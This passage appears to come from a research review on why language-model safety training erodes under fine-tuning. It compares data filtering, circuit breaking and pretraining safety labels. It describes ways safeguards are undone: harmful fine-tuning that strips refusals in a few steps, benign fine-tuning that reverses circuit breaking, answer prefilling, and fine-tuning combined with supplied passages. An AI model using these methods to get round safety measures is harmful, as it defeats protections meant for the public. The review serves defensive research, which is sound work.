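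In the second set of experiments, the researchers trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples started with better scores, but their scores then fell faster and ended lower. The decline soon levelled off, which the researchers attribute to the models having nearly returned to their pretrained behaviour. They saw a similar rebound when they trained on negative reviews before positive ones, so the effect is not specific to safety.

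This result conflicts with the theory it is supposed to confirm. If the change is inversely proportional to dataset size, more alignment data should make the behaviour more durable. But in the experiment, models trained on ten times as much alignment data lost the behaviour faster.

The results matched the predictions about scale more closely. The initial decline was steeper in larger Qwen models, across sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and in versions of TinyLlama saved later in pretraining, after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens.

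Bach and colleagues sorted harmless examples by gradient size and trained models on them. After training on the examples with the largest gradients, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct had a KL divergence of 0.14 from its pretrained version and 0.25 from its aligned version. After training on examples with middling gradients, the figures were 0.18 and 0.17. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern, so the examples that did the most damage also left the models closer to their pretrained versions than the middling examples did. The team then checked whether training on these examples reverses the weight changes made during alignment. They found only modest correlations, of 0.18 to 0.41, in parts of the last layer and none in the middle layers. There is therefore little sign that the training reversed those weight changes, even though the models' behaviour moved towards that of the base model.

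### Knowledge that pretraining left out

If fine-tuning works by selecting from what a model learned in pretraining, it should need far more data for a subject that pretraining never covered, because it would have to teach that subject from scratch.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing the pretraining data. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on unfiltered data and the others on data from which they had removed documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Milder versions passed such documents to a classifier for a second check.

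The researchers measured the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless facts. Always picking the longest option gets 46% of these right, compared with about 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second format, they compared the probabilities a model gave to each answer without showing it the options together.

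| Test | Unfiltered model | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Sensitive biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning on 24,453 scientific papers about the missing subjects, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout. The 100 harmful examples that removed most of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals contained about one ten-thousandth as much text. The models and tests differ, but the gap in the amount of text is too large for those differences to matter much.

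The most informative comparison is with models that had learned the biology and then received a safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's hidden states on chosen subjects. Before further training, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, with no special biology in it, quickly undid the circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. The circuit-broken models still contained knowledge that fine-tuning could recover, while the filtered models did not.

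Filtering did not stop the models from using a supplied passage that contained the answer. Fine-tuning combined with such a passage defeated every safeguard O'Brien and colleagues tried, including filtering together with circuit breaking. They also point out that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run a hundred can run more, and they expect good training data to be harder to obtain. Their models had no instruction training and did not refuse requests, so the results concern what a model knows, not whether it is willing to help.

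That distinction may explain why filtering does not always help. The team tested models that other researchers had trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed, and these did not consistently withstand fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. The team suggests that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents. A model can learn to be rude or to comply with any request from almost any text, because these tendencies require no precise knowledge.

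### Safety habits placed in pretraining

Filtering can fail even for facts if the model can work out the missing ones from what remains. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using an invented world of drugs and their effects. They trained small models with 135 million weights and counted an answer as harmful only if it named a drug that produces a given dangerous effect. Their filter removed every statement of that kind but kept ordinary descriptions of side effects, which contain the same facts in the opposite order.

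After safety training, the filtered model refused direct requests. When the researchers supplied the start of an answer, it gave the harmful information 30.6% of the time, and after harmless fine-tuning it did so 43.2% of the time. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect cut both figures almost to zero. But accuracy on safe questions also fell, from 73.5% to 53.9%, so making a model truly ignorant may require removing much that is useful.

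The researchers propose teaching a safety habit during pretraining instead. They divided ordinary pretraining text into segments of up to about 100 words and used a small classifier to label each segment as safe or unsafe. They then inserted the labels into the text and ended the document after any unsafe segment. A model trained on this text learns to label what it has just written and to stop if the label is unsafe. In the invented world, adding these labels to the filtered data reduced the two rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, with 75.0% accuracy on safe questions.

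Li and colleagues then pretrained a model with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of labelled web text, and added the same labels to its later instruction training. It recognised 91.2% of unsafe answers, compared with 80.4% for a model trained with the labels only during instruction training. It also kept recognising unsafe answers for longer under harmful fine-tuning.

Those tests assumed that the provider controls the fine-tuning. The provider mixed about 30 of the original instruction examples into the customer's data and prompted the model to begin each answer with a safety judgement. Without these two measures, the habit was much weaker.

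| Fine-tuning data | Harmful-answer rate with both measures | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 0% | 20.75% |
| Harmful examples | 7% | 79.5% |

This result is hard to reconcile with the data-volume account. The labels appeared throughout all 100 billion tokens of pretraining, so if durability depended on data volume, the habit should have been about as durable as the model's grasp of the text itself. A small amount of harmful data still overrode it. The test is imperfect because the model learned to judge text during pretraining but learned to refuse requests only afterwards. Still, a habit can evidently be present from the start of training and remain easy to override.

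### The predictions compared

| Test | A few sensitive directions | Data volume | Stored capacity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless fine-tuning | Almost no effect if updates are random; slow then rapid loss if curvature bends them | Drift towards the base model | Refusals may weaken, but missing knowledge stays missing | Refusals often weaken, mostly in the first steps. Behaviour moves towards the base model. Filtered knowledge did not return. |
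| Harmful fine-tuning | Loss from the first step | Rapid return to the base model's behaviour | Rapid if the model has the knowledge, slow if it does not | Six steps removed most of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals. Filtered models still resisted after about 10,000. |
| Larger models | Less random overlap; no clear prediction from curvature | Stronger rebound | Less training needed, because the model holds more | Rebound grew with size, against the random-overlap prediction. |
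| Safety placed in pretraining | No clear prediction | Lasts in proportion to its share of the data | Missing knowledge lasts; a habit can be overridden | Filtering lasted. Safety labels gave way to harmful examples without the provider's measures. |

The stored-capacity account fits all four rows, partly because it predicts less than the others. It does not predict the number of steps or explain why training on summaries or maths problems should weaken refusals. The best-supported explanation for the weakening is still the one from Llama-2-7B-Chat, that large early steps change how the model's answers begin.
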